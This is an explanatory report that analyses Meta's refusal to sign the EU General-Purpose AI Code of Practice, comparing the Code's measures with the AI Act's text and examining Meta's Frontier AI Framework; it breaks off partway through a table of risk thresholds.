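# Meta's refusal to sign the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

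## The EU rules for general-purpose AI and Meta's decision of July 2025

On 18 July 2025 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops the Llama AI models, announced that it would not sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary and describes measures that AI developers can take to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's AI law, whose rules for general-purpose models were to start applying two weeks later. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in a LinkedIn post, which Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes his complaint that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

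When Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, it turned down one way of proving that it complies with the AI Act, along with the specific measures in the code. It is still bound by the Act and could not have opted out. How much Meta avoided by refusing depends on what the Act already requires.

### What the Act requires of model developers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this chapter through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on the day of Meta's refusal, sets out how it interprets the rules. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can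 interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is covered by the Act as its provider, even if it offers the model as a free download.

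*Article 53* of the AI Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation on its model's training, testing and evaluation, and to give it to the authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

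Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Training computation rises roughly with the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both. Under the guidelines, a developer must also count the computation used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including data it later discards. If it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, it need not count the parent's training.

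Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan and reserve computing capacity in advance, so the two weeks can start before the main training run. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must show this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with good mitigations still has the risks they address.

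*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places extra duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify how many tests are enough, who should run them or how much risk is too much. The Code's drafters had to answer such questions, and almost any specific answer will look to someone like an addition to the law.

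### How the Code came about

Under *Article 56*, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that cover Articles 53 and 55, and the deadline for the first was 2 May 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. They started in September 2024 and took comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders over several drafts, as Andrews recounts in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model developers had privileged access to the drafters through dedicated workshops, while most other participants relied on written comments and large plenary meetings.

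The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Throughout the drafting, industry groups had complained that the drafts were too restrictive, and civil society groups that the drafters deferred to technology companies. Several members of the European Parliament now alleged that last-minute changes had weakened the provisions on risk assessment and public transparency. They also objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft when Parliament had not. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, said that the Code was overly prescriptive and went beyond the Act. Meta was therefore not alone in the charge that Kaplan made on 18 July.

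The Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters offer all providers a way to meet Article 53. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises both. Under the transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard documentation form, keep it for at least ten years and normally respond within 14 days to requests from companies building on the model. Under the copyright chapter, they commit not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data from the web, to follow the machine-readable instructions websites use to exclude crawlers, and to give rightsholders a way to complain. The Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the safety chapter") applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Their commitments include writing a safety framework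 and sending the AI Office a report on each such model before release.

A provider can sign individual chapters of the Code. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits only for the duties that chapter covers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta could have signed the transparency and copyright chapters and refused the safety chapter, but it signed nothing. The Commission explained the consequences of a partial signature only on the day of Meta's announcement, so the company may not have considered that option. But the Commission has set no deadline for signing and lets signatories withdraw at any time, so Meta has been able to sign individual chapters ever since.

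### What a signature changes in law

Companies have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign the Code, but they prove compliance differently. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code, and the Commission will then focus on checking that adherence. A provider that has not signed must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Articles 53 and 55), and the Commission judges whether they are adequate.

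Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Under the Act, companies that follow harmonised European standards receive a presumption of conformity, which means they are taken to comply unless someone shows otherwise. The Code is a stopgap until those standards exist, and following it does not carry that presumption.

Under the guidelines, the Commission expects a company in Meta's position to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. The company may make its case in another way, but the suggestion leaves the Code as the obvious standard of comparison, even for a developer that has rejected it. If Meta believes that some of the Code's measures exceed the Act, it would have to identify them in any gap analysis and explain why it can omit them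 without breaching Article 55.

The Commission says that providers that have not signed the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation, for as long as each model exists. Its stated reason is that the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply, including how they modify their models over time. The Commission gives no number or minimum for these requests, so this is a warning about likely supervision and creates no new duty.

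Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor when setting fines, depending on the circumstances. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, it "shall" take account of commitments made in codes of practice. Neither text guarantees a reduction of any particular size, and neither makes refusal to sign an offence. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the ceiling for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, giving incomplete or misleading answers to an information request, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or denying access to a model. A provider outside the Code that receives more requests therefore has more occasions on which it could incur a fine.

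When Meta refused to sign, the Code's voluntary status also had a limit, because the Act allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and so give it "general validity" across the EU. It was not entirely clear what this would have meant for a company that had refused to sign, but it could well have left less room for alternative means of compliance. Under *Article 56*, as amended in July 2026, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate but can no longer approve one in this way.

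### The calendar

- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the Code.
- 18 July 2025: Meta refuses to sign, and the Commission publishes its guidelines.
- 1 August 2025: the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate. By this date the Commission also wanted existing providers to sign.
- 2 August 2025: the duties in Articles 53 and 55 start to apply to newly released models.
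- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains its enforcement powers, including the power to fine.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

Meta decided before the EU institutions had formally endorsed the Code, and with little or no time to study the final guidelines. Refusing had few immediate consequences, because the Commission could not take enforcement action against anyone during the first year that the duties applied. It still expected developers with a systemic-risk model in training to notify it by mid-August 2025. Providers had two years to bring models already on the market into compliance. The guidelines treat everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, so on that reading later versions of an older model also have until 2027.

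The Commission also promised to treat signatories that could not implement everything at once as acting in good faith. A developer that wanted more time could therefore have signed and asked for it, so the tight schedule alone is a weak reason for refusing.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify the AI rules. It kept the 10^25 threshold and the duties of Article 53.

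### Three readings of the refusal

Meta may have had a principled legal objection, wanted to protect open release, or been unwilling to take on the safety chapter's obligations. It could have had all three motives, but they are worth separating because each leads to different expectations about what Meta would say and do.

A developer with a legal objection to the Code should be able to name the specific measures it objects to and the articles of the Act they exceed. Such a developer also has no objection to the Act itself and should comply with it by other means. Some of that compliance would be public, such as the summary of training content, but much of it would not. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes a confidential channel through which developers outside the Code send their compliance reports, so outsiders cannot tell from silence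 alone whether Meta has filed one.

Meta may have refused to sign the Code to protect its practice of releasing models openly. It was known in AI for publishing the trained parameters, or weights, of its Llama models, so that people could download, run and modify them. A developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, or monitor how they use them on their own machines. If Meta was protecting this practice, it should have objected to the terms that open weights cannot meet, and those objections should not apply to models it keeps on its own servers. Two facts fit poorly with this explanation. The Code's transparency chapter exempts open-source models without systemic risk, so it poses little threat to their release. Part of the difficulty also comes from the Act, which lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model from the market whether or not the provider has signed the Code.

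A developer that wanted to avoid the obligations would probably also cite legal uncertainty, so Kaplan's statement cannot settle whether Meta wanted to avoid them. Such a developer's own safety rules should lack measures that the safety chapter asks for, and it would not add them after August 2025. But a sincere legal objector might also leave out a measure that it thinks the Act does not require. The evidence for avoidance would be stronger if, in July 2025, Meta lacked a practice that Article 55 plainly requires, such as reporting serious incidents, and did not adopt it later.

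## Meta's stated objections and the text of the AI Act

Kaplan's post is short. The fullest version appears in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. He made four claims in it:

- The Code creates legal uncertainties for model developers.
- Some of its measures go far beyond the scope of the AI Act.
- Businesses and policymakers across Europe oppose "this regulation", and 44 of Europe's largest businesses had signed a letter asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock".
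- The overreach will "throttle" work on frontier AI in Europe and hold back European firms whose products depend on such models.

Kaplan did not name any measure of the Code or article of the Act, so anyone testing his claim about scope has to work out which measures he considers excessive. He also did not mention open-weight models. His claim about European business is easier to check because the letter is public.

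### The companies' letter

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, a group of European business leaders wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three other commissioners. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 signatories, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the French AI developer Mistral and a few trade associations. The signatories accepted that AI needs regulation but complained of "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations" and asked for a two-year pause.

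The signatories wanted a pause in the Act. According to the passage that Out-Law News quotes, it would have covered the duties on high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026, and those on general-purpose models, due in August 2025. The signatories mentioned the Code only to complain that it "has yet to be released". The letter therefore supports Kaplan's claim that many large European companies found the rules burdensome. It cannot support his claim that the Code exceeds the Act, because the signatories had not seen the final Code. Two of the letter's signatories that develop general-purpose models, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, later signed the Code, according to the European Commission's list.

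Kaplan seems to have got some names wrong. The TipRanks version of his post lists Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP as signatories, but only Airbus and BNP Paribas are on RCR Wireless's list, which also includes Siemens Energy, a separate company from Siemens. LatestLY's *Meta Refuses To Sign EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes the same sentence with "over 40" businesses and no names, so Kaplan may have edited the post. Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, had refused to sign a letter calling for delay because he thought it did not go far enough in addressing problems in the legislation, according to a Reuters report carried in Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025). Alphabet and Meta had signed that letter, so it was probably not the one Kaplan cited. Siemens was if anything more critical than the companies that signed, but its complaint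 was also about the legislation.

The Commission turned the request down and would not offer a general grace period at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the rules if standards and guidelines were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned.

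Kaplan gave no figures for his prediction that the Code would hold back European AI. Much of the cost he had in mind must come from the Act, which applies to Meta whether or not it signs, so refusing could save it only what the Code adds. A European company that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the safety chapter. It could still lose out if the chapter led a developer to delay or withhold a model in Europe, but Kaplan did not say that Meta would do so.

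### Meta's position before the final text

Meta had opposed the Code well before it was finished. On 4 February 2025, between the second and third drafts, Kaplan spoke at Meta's EU Innovation Day in Brussels. Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025) reports that he called the planned Code "unworkable and infeasible" and opposed signing it. He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source AI models.

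Over the next five months, the drafters gave industry some of what it wanted. LexBlog notes that they dropped a commitment to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from third parties. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, finds that they also cut detail on what a developer's risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles. Meta's position did not change. Perhaps the measures it minded most had survived, or perhaps it would not have signed any version the drafters were likely to write. Kaplan's July post omitted the complaint about open-source models, which had been his most specific point in February.

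Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's chief AI scientist was among more than 150 signatories of an open letter against the draft AI Act in June 2023. The signatories warned that the law could drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. One employee's signature does not establish a company's position, but Kaplan made much the same argument two years later.

Meta kept lobbying after it refused to sign. The German parliament's lobby register shows that its German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a three-page paper on 5 September 2025. The entry, Facebook Germany's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025) ("Changes to the EU regulatory framework for AI"), calls for the EU to revise and harmonise the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the transparency templates. Ten days later the subsidiary sent the digital ministry another paper, and the stated aim in that entry includes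 targeted changes to the AI Act to clarify duties and reduce administrative burdens. A company can consistently think both that the Code exceeds the Act and that the Act is too strict, but the second opinion gives it a reason not to sign the Code even if the first is wrong.

### What "beyond the scope" could mean

In one sense a voluntary code cannot exceed the law, because nobody has to sign it. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter took roughly this view. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, they say the chapter specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations, which leaves room for other ways. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, also describes the Code as voluntary and not intended to impose new duties.

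This answer is a little too simple. Under the gap analysis the Commission suggests, a measure with no basis in the Act could still put pressure on a company that never agreed to it, so Kaplan's claim should be tested properly.

Whether the Code goes beyond the Act depends on which article it is compared with. Article 55(1) sets out four duties, in points (a) to (d), in a single sentence each, so almost any concrete measure goes beyond its wording. But Article 56 gives codes of practice a broader role. They should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the type and nature of the systemic risks and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing them. A code that only repeated Article 55 would not meet this requirement. The main limit is that measures for managing risks must be proportionate to those risks.

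Two other parts of the Act help with interpretation. Annex XI lists what a developer's technical documentation must contain. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain what lawmakers had in mind. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recitals 110 to 115 deal with systemic risk. The useful ones here are 110 (the kinds of risk), 114 (what developers should do about them) and 115 (incidents and cybersecurity), since 111 to 113 are mostly about which models count as posing systemic risk.

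### Reports without a request

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, under which signatories send the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. The law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the report covers the risks the developer has identified, its analysis of them and its mitigations.

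There is a decent case that requiring a risk report before release exceeds the Act. Under Article 53, developers must give the AI Office their technical documentation only on request. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI adds a description of evaluation methods and results and of any adversarial testing, but this is also provided only on request. The Act does require developers to notify the Commission unprompted when a model reaches the computing threshold, and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could easily have added risk assessments to these duties. A report due before release also looks a little like an application for approval, which the Act does not require, although signatories do not have to wait for the AI Office to approve anything.

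Under Article 56, the AI Office must aim to ensure that participants in a code "report regularly" on the measures they have taken and the outcomes. Lawmakers therefore expected companies that join a code to send reports without waiting for a request. Companies that don't join must also report their measures.

Kaplan has a point if he was comparing the Model Report with Articles 53 and 55 alone, since neither requires such a report before each release. His point is weaker if he was comparing it with the whole Act, because Article 56 provides for this kind of reporting, to which the Code adds a deadline and considerable detail.

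### Independent external evaluators

The requirement to bring in outside evaluators is probably the best support for Meta's claim that the Code goes beyond the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe, or have made reasonable efforts and cannot find suitable evaluators. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety mitigations.

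Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models and conduct adversarial testing, but it does not mention external evaluators. Annex XI requires a description, "where applicable", of "internal and/or external adversarial testing", and Recital 114 refers to testing, "as appropriate", through "internal or independent external testing". Lawmakers evidently considered external testing and left it optional. The Code makes it the default and requires developers to justify omitting it.

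*AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry lobbying paper in the German register, had already spelled out this objection. It criticised the drafts for requiring third-party risk assessments at every step of development, which it described as contrary to the Act's risk-based approach. That argument would be strong against such a blanket requirement, but it is weaker against the final text, which applies only to models with systemic risk and has the two exceptions. The first draft suggested the AI Office itself as one of the testers, The Decoder reported in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*.

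The measure can be defended using two phrases in the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects "the state of the art", and if good practice for the most capable models includes independent testing, a developer that tests only in-house may not meet that requirement. The phrase "as appropriate" also implies that external testing is sometimes appropriate. Someone has to decide when, and a code of practice seems a reasonable place to do it.

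This defence shows that the drafters could require external testing in some cases, but not that external testing should be the default. A lawyer could fairly object that the Code removes a choice the Act left to developers. Even so, "far beyond the scope" is too strong, because the Act itself mentions external testing twice.

### Harmful manipulation

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

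Article 55 requires developers to assess "possible systemic risks" but does not list any. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable models. A critic could say that manipulation does not meet this definition, because cheap, small models can already write propaganda, and its success may depend more on who can distribute it than on how capable the model is. Recital 110 lists weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control in almost the same terms as the Code, but does not list manipulation under that name.

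The recital comes close, though, because it refers to negative effects on democratic processes and to models facilitating disinformation, with threats to democratic values and human rights. Article 56 also expressly includes identifying the type and nature of systemic risks among the matters a code should cover, and choosing risks for every signatory to assess is well within that task. The code's list of four risks is narrower than the recital in one respect. It omits harmful bias and discriminatory content, which the recital mentions, although a signatory may still have to consider them when it looks for other risks.

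The objection about manipulation is weak as a claim about the scope of the Act. The critic's argument about capabilities could still be right, but it would be an argument that the drafters misjudged the risk, and it would need evidence of how much a more capable model helps a manipulator.

### Governance and risk culture

The safety chapter also commits signatories to assigning responsibility for systemic risk at different levels of the company, including oversight by senior management where appropriate, and to giving the people responsible enough resources. Signatories also agree to promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by letting staff challenge decisions about risk and not retaliating against employees who report concerns.

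Article 55 covers models and what the provider does about their risks, but not management structure. Article 17, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The Act has no equivalent article for general-purpose models, which suggests that lawmakers left the matter to their developers.

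Recital 114, however, says that these developers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, and gives as an example "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes". This supports assigning responsibilities well, since a company can hardly manage a risk continuously if nobody is responsible for it. It gives less support for requiring a healthy risk culture, which is not a process and would be hard for a regulator to assess. The example also comes from a recital, so a developer that managed its risks well by other means would probably still comply with Article 55.

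Besides the measure on external evaluators, the risk-culture measure is therefore the only other one against which Meta could make a respectable legal argument. The risk-culture measure would be an odd reason to refuse the whole Code, because it is loosely worded and costs little compared with testing a frontier model.

The measures on serious incidents and cybersecurity, under points (c) and (d) of Article 55, are easier to defend. For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act sets fixed deadlines only for high-risk systems, in Article 73, so BCLP is mistaken in describing these as the Act's own timelines. The deadlines still put numbers on a duty that Article 55 already imposes. On cybersecurity, Recital 115 mentions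 model theft, accidental leaks and the protection of model weights, so the subject clearly belongs in the Code, although how much protection is "adequate" is open to argument.

### The copyright chapter

Article 53 requires a copyright policy that must, in particular, identify and respect rights reservations, by which rightsholders opt out of having their works mined for data. The Code contains five measures on copyright (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). One of them goes beyond data collection and commits signatories to work to prevent outputs that infringe copyright.

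The Act itself requires providers to respect copyright opt-outs. The code requires signatories to follow robots.txt, the file that websites use to give instructions to crawlers, and other suitable machine-readable signals. This is more demanding than following robots.txt alone, but the Act already calls for "state-of-the-art technologies" to identify and respect opt-outs. The code's rule against bypassing paywalls follows EU copyright law, whose exception for data mining covers only works to which the user has lawful access.

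The measures on outputs and complaints are more debatable. A developer could argue that a copyright policy is about how it collects training data, and that courts should decide when an output infringes. But the Act refers to EU copyright law in general, which protects works against unlawful copying at any stage. Article 53 doesn't mention complaints, so the contact point is a small addition to what the Act requires.

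Some industry complaints about the Code's scope concerned requirements already in the Act. The unsigned German paper also objected that the draft Code would make developers disclose details of their models' parameters and energy use. Annex XI already requires developers to document the number of parameters, the computing resources used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption. The paper had a stronger case against publishing this information, since the Act only requires developers to give it to the authorities on request.

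### Legal uncertainty inside and outside the Code

Kaplan did not say what the legal uncertainties were either, but law firms found some. Paul, Weiss finds it unclear what a systemic risk framework should contain, now that the drafters have removed much of the detail. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes extensive obligations and open questions, for instance about the criteria for reporting incidents. The Code's status was also unsettled on 18 July, because the member states and the AI Office had not yet approved it, although Kroet reported that the member states could do so as early as 22 July.

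Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is in some tension with his complaint about scope. The drafters could make the Code clearer by adding detail, but any detail that isn't in Article 55 exposes them to the charge of overreach. When they cut detail to make the Code less prescriptive, they also made it less certain. Kaplan can be right about both problems, in different measures of the Code, but the drafters could not easily have fixed both.

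A company outside the Code faces more uncertainty, which is a difficulty for his argument. It has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate, guided only by the four sentences of Article 55, with no published example of what has satisfied the Commission. Andrews reported that the Commission promised signatories more legal certainty. The Commission had an interest in saying so, but the promise is plausible. A signatory may not know precisely what a good framework looks like, but it knows that it needs one, when to submit it and which four risks it must cover.

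Signatories face one uncertainty that other companies avoid. The Commission will check whether they keep their commitments, some of which may be stricter than the law. For example, a signatory that tests a model thoroughly in-house but doesn't hire the external evaluators that the Code calls for may have complied with Article 55 and still have broken a public commitment. It is not clear how the Commission would treat this. The company could try to show that its testing was an adequate alternative, but its commitment to external evaluation would make this awkward to argue. Future versions of the Code are less of a worry. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* it will invite signatories to sign any updated text, so signing in 2025 does not commit a company to later versions.

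A developer might also prefer the uncertainty, because a vague standard, unlike a specific commitment, gives it room to argue that its existing practices are good enough. That would be a sensible business reason not to sign, but it is nearly the opposite of the reason Kaplan gave.

### The adequacy assessment

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the finding linked the Code's twelve commitments to particular parts of the Act, including both sections of Annex XI and the Article 55 duties on incidents and cybersecurity.

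The assessment under Article 56 concerns whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. A code that covered all of them and added unrelated duties could pass, so the assessment is not an official rejection of Meta's complaint. The Commission was also hardly a neutral judge, because its own AI Office had organised the drafting. The Board's opinion is slightly stronger evidence about scope, because its members represent the governments that negotiated the Act and could have objected if they thought the Code went beyond what they had agreed.

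The law firms' commentary does not settle whether the Code goes beyond the AI Act either. Technology's Legal Edge stresses that the Code is not meant to create new duties. Paul, Weiss and Latham & Watkins write mostly for clients who have to comply, and their doubts are about what the measures mean in practice. This supports Kaplan's claim that the Code creates legal uncertainty more than his claim that it exceeds the Act's scope.

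### What the objections reveal about motive

A reasonable lawyer could object to the Code's default of external evaluation and to its risk-culture measure, and could make a weaker case against the Model Report. But these arguments come from comparing the Code with the Act, and Kaplan made none of them, so the possibility of a principled legal objection is not evidence that Meta held one. A LinkedIn post is not suited to detailed legal argument, and Meta may well have made a fuller case in private, as its paper for the German economy ministry suggests. Still, Kaplan did not name the measure Meta considered worst, which would have added only one sentence to a statement that already included a list of companies.

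Objections about scope also do not explain why Meta refused the whole code. They are strongest against the safety chapter, weaker against the copyright chapter, and weakest against the transparency chapter, whose documentation form largely follows Annex XI. If Meta's reason was that particular measures exceeded the Act, it could have accepted the transparency chapter.

Much of what Kaplan said sounds more like an objection to EU policy than to the Code's legal basis. He began by saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and cited in support a letter about delaying the Act. Meta's German subsidiary then lobbied for changes to the Act as well as the Code. A company may sincerely think a law is bad and decline to help it work smoothly. That would be a principled reason for refusing to sign, but a political one, and it would not depend on whether any measure in the Code exceeds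 Article 55.

It would also have to be compatible with Meta's decision a year later to sign a different code under the same Act, on identifying AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) announced that decision in July 2026. Meta is therefore willing to sign a code under the AI Act when the contents suit it.

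## What Meta's own safety framework said in July 2025

When Meta refused to sign the Code, it already had its own safety rules for its most capable models. It had published them as the Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, the day before Kaplan told an audience in Brussels that the planned Code was unworkable. The framework shows which safety practices Meta had accepted voluntarily, and so how much the safety chapter would have required it to change.

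Meta had promised such a document at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to identify thresholds for "intolerable risk" and to be open about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had made the commitment but not published a framework, including Mistral, which signed the EU Code.

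### Which version applied

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework was in force on 18 July. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) dates it to 14 July 2025, four days after the final Code came out on 10 July. If Meta had rewritten its rules then, anything it left out could be a response to the Code.

The July date is almost certainly too late. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) already lists version 1.1, and the institute stopped gathering evidence for that edition on 24 June. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates version 1.1 to 3 February, and Meta (2025) still calls it "the first iteration". The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor, has entries only for 3 February 2025 and 7 April 2026. The winter edition of the index links to the same address that Meta gave in its February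 announcement, so the July date may come from a new upload of the file.

Meta has not explained what version 1.1 changed, but its substance seems unchanged since February. The passage defining the thresholds matches, word for word, the one quoted in the March edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The one possible sign of an edit is that the December edition lists Meta among the developers that specify when they evaluate their models, and the March edition does not. But METR may have read the same text differently. Version 1.1 was probably a minor correction that Meta thought too small to log. The gaps in the framework therefore show how Meta worked before the final Code existed, not how it reacted to the Code.

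### Scope and process

The framework covers only catastrophic outcomes that could result directly from developing or releasing a frontier model. Meta has a wider governance programme for other risks, so it may still address a risk that the framework leaves out.

Meta defines the models its framework covers in two ways. The section on scope includes forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, while the appendix includes only models that exceed them. If a company that is catching up built a model that only equalled its competitors', the model would fall outside the appendix's definition. Meta used this narrower wording when it described the old definition in its 2026 change log. The AI Act's computing threshold, by contrast, applies regardless of how a model compares with others.

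Meta divides its process into three stages:

- **Anticipate.** Meta compares the planned model with similar ones, its own and other companies', to form a "reference class" that guides later testing. It also holds periodic workshops to look for new ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe.
- **Evaluate and mitigate.** Meta assesses the risks, tests the model during training and adds safeguards. It has no fixed set of tests. A model that becomes good enough at coding, for example, would typically get a cybersecurity evaluation. The safeguards include further training, filters against misuse, blocking by location and staged release.
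- **Decide.** Staff review the risk that remains after mitigation, and a leadership team decides whether to approve the release.

Meta says it tests models with the tools an attacker might add and takes the planned form of release into account. This is especially important for open-weight models, which Meta cannot monitor after release.

### Which risks count

Most developers set their thresholds by capability, such as a given level of hacking skill. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and works backwards to the threat scenarios that could cause it, then to the capabilities a model would need. Meta argues that capabilities change quickly and have good uses as well as bad ones, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes Meta's framework from others because Meta uses the term "risk thresholds".

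An outcome has to pass four tests to be included:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to it and define at least one threat scenario on that path that it can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring it about with existing tools at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the effects would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy them.

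Six outcomes passed, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical and biological weapons.

| Outcome | What a threat scenario looks like |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated attack on a well-protected corporate network | The model carries out a ransom attack or steals vital company secrets from start to finish, cheaply or quickly |
| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
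| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through fraud | The model runs long scams, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money |
| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills | Small groups succeed at complex chemical or biological work |
| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group scales up production of such an agent, or makes a weaker one as dangerous |
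| CB 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster |

The list leaves out loss of control over a model, large-scale manipulation, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Automated AI research appears only as something that might make a model more capable. Meta says it wants to focus on the most urgent outcomes rather than "theoretical risks", but as Stelling and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain which test each excluded category fails. Perhaps Meta left out loss of control because it is hard to simulate, and manipulation because it works too gradually. But that is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of fraud, which also does its damage gradually and, in long scams, works by manipulating the victims.

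### The three thresholds

Meta assigns each model to one of three levels, and the lowest is "moderate".

| Level | Test | Rule | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model helps significantly with a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
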